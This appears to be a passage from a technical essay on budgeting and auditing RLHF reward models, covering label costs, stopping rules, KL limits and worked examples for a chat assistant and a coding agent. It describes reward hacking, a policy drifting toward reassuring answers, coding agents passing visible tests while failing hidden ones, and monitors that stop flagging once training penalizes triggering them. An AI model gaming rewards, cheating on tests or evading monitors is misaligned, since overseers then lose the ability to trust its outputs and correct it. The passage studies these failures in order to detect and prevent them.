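$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

If every response costs the same, the budget fixes $ns$, and the bound is smallest with one response per prompt. If processing a new prompt costs $\kappa$ times as much as generating a response, the best number of responses per prompt is $\kappa^{2/3}$, or one if $\kappa^{2/3}$ is less than one. For example, the best number is four when $\kappa = 8$.

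The same reasoning may apply to human work, though the theorem doesn't cover it. A doctor who has to read a long patient record before judging answers could reasonably compare several pairs of answers for that patient.

Tang and colleagues' bound suggests which kind of preference labels to collect, though they do not derive a rule for how many. The coverage factor, which magnifies the reward model's error, is about 9.5 for the policy that gives reassuring answers 30% of the time. Labeling that policy's own outputs would reduce the factor to 1. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, achieving the same bound by labeling outputs from the old distribution would take about 90 times as many labels. This worst-case comparison supports labeling current outputs when the policy has moved far from that distribution.

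### Asking for more evidence when mistakes are severe

The purchasing rule counts average improvement, so it gives almost no weight to rare disasters. To decide whether to loosen a limit, the developer should compare the likely benefit with the possible harm. If loosening gains $G$ when it is safe and loses $L$ when it exposes a serious fault, it is worthwhile only if the probability of such a fault is below

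$$\frac{G}{G + L}$$

If the developer stands to gain $50,000 or lose $50,000, it can accept up to a 50% chance of the loss. If the possible loss is $5 million and the gain is unchanged, the limit is about 1%. For irreversible harm, such as a user's death, no average accuracy is enough to justify loosening regularization, and the developer also needs targeted tests for the dangers it can identify.

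Because tightening a limit is easy to reverse, it makes sense to do it even on weak evidence, and to loosen the limit only on strong evidence. If the tightening proves unnecessary, the developer has lost some improvement for a few weeks.

The developer should keep the limit in place while waiting for new labels. Further training would exploit the errors that the labels are meant to correct, and it would move the policy away from the outputs that people are judging. Before tightening the limit, the developer should save the suspect checkpoint and sample its outputs. In the meantime, it can give users an earlier checkpoint.

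### Watching training between audits

Liu and colleagues count monitoring and relabeling among the continuing costs of a reward model. Between audits, developers can watch for warning signs, but every published signal gives false alarms or misses some problems.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), severe overoptimization routinely occurs even under strict KL limits, so KL divergence is a poor warning sign.

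Repeated evaluation is more promising. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated training runs, 60% of which overoptimized while the rest kept improving. Stopping a run when its evaluation score fell twice in a row caught 99% of the overoptimized runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught only 38% and wrongly stopped 25%, because the loss levels off in both kinds of run.

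These results depend on how noisy the evaluation is. If the score is a win rate near 50%, the noise levels they tested correspond to the following numbers of human comparisons at each checkpoint:

| Standard error of the score | Comparisons per checkpoint | Healthy runs wrongly stopped | Bad runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 280 | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 5 points | 100 | 7.2% | 11.1% |
| 12 points | 17 | 14.0% | 30.4% |

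The default was one evaluation after every 15% of training, or about six per run. With 100 comparisons each, that would cost about $670 at the ordinary chat price. But the simulated bad runs lost 10 to 30 points after their peak, and a slower decline would be harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the rule on real training runs.

Other signals need no new labels. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model that compresses each response into a small set of features. The developer records the typical range of these features for reference-policy responses, then tracks the share of current responses that fall far outside it. That share stayed low early in training and rose sharply as overoptimization began. But the pattern did not appear in standard reward models, so the developer would have to train this kind. GPT-4 identified the bad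 responses by looking for faults such as repetition and excessive caution, so a fluent, reassuring answer might not stand out.

Automatic detectors also make many mistakes in simpler settings. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested six detectors on games and control tasks. About 22% of the alarms were false, and the detectors missed 18% of real cases. Some of them compare the proxy with the true objective, which a developer relying on preference labels cannot observe directly.

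Whatever signal the developer uses, training should not optimize against it directly. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal states. After training that penalized the model directly for triggering its monitor, the monitors flagged none of a fixed set of 553 labeled responses, even though the set included known cases of reward hacking. Because the responses had not changed, this showed that the monitors had stopped working. When the monitor only adjusted the reward, it still flagged nearly all the bad responses, with few false alarms. A developer who uses a monitor in training should keep a separate one, or human judgments, for checking the result.

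### Trying the procedure on a chat assistant

Suppose the developer with the reassuring answers runs the audit, and the reward model matches people on 72% of old pairs and 62% of current ones. People agree with each other 75% of the time on both sets. Given this pattern, the developer should collect labels on current outputs.

About 155 of the 370 current pairs compare a reassuring answer with a plain one. The reward model scores the reassuring answer higher in nearly all of them, but people prefer it in only 70, or 45%. The 95% interval is 37% to 53%, which excludes the 65% estimated from the old labels. The audit has therefore found a specific error as well as a drop in average accuracy.

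The developer returns users to an earlier checkpoint and buys 1,000 more comparisons of the suspect policy's outputs for about $1,110. If one standard deviation of gold reward is worth $1 million, an improvement of about 0.001 standard deviations covers the cost. An improvement that small is far below what the developer could measure, so a detailed calculation isn't worth the effort. The developer then retrains the reward model on all the labels and retrains the policy, starting from the reference policy.

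A fresh audit of the new policy costs about $1,230, since the setup is already paid for. If accuracy has recovered and people prefer the new policy to the earlier checkpoint, the developer can start loosening the penalty. If the assistant also answers medical questions, doctors should first check its answers to prompts such as questions about stopping a prescribed drug.

At $1.11 a label, the purchasing rule would also justify a total of about 67,500 labels of the old kind. The extra 47,500 would cost about $53,000 and add improvement worth $94,000. But the developer should spend first on labels for current outputs, because the audit found the fault there.

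If people had preferred reassurance in 65% of the mixed pairs instead, the developer would need better-informed judges.

### Trying it on an agent that only experts can judge

Now suppose the model is an agent that completes software projects, and an engineer needs an hour to compare two attempts. At $167 a comparison, the full audit would cost about $250,000. Having two engineers compare each of 100 current pairs would reduce the cost to about $33,000 but raise the margin of error to 10 points. This smaller audit could detect that the reward model is little better than guessing, but not a 5-point drop in its accuracy.

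Automatic tests can detect some cheating. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, an agent sees some of the tests for a program while others stay hidden. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is suspicious. This check raised some false alarms, because honest programs can also fail on new cases. It also missed some cheating, although that was rare on clearly specified problems. Engineers should therefore review the flagged programs and a random sample of the rest.

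Under the purchasing rule, a developer with $V$ = $1 million and $b$ = 0.5 should buy only about 590 comparisons at $167 each. That is too few to train a useful reward model if Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 applies. Buying 5,000 comparisons would be optimal if $V$ were about $9.7 million. A developer who expects a lower $V$ than that should keep the agent close to its reference policy and spend the engineers' time on audits and targeted tests.

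The case for a tight limit is even stronger if the agent can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a customer's records. Reviewing 300 random tasks at an hour each would cost about $50,000. If the engineers found no serious failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten failures a day for an agent that completes 1,000 tasks. Requiring a person to approve every irreversible action would reduce the harm from each failure, and would probably cost less than proving that the agent is safe without it.
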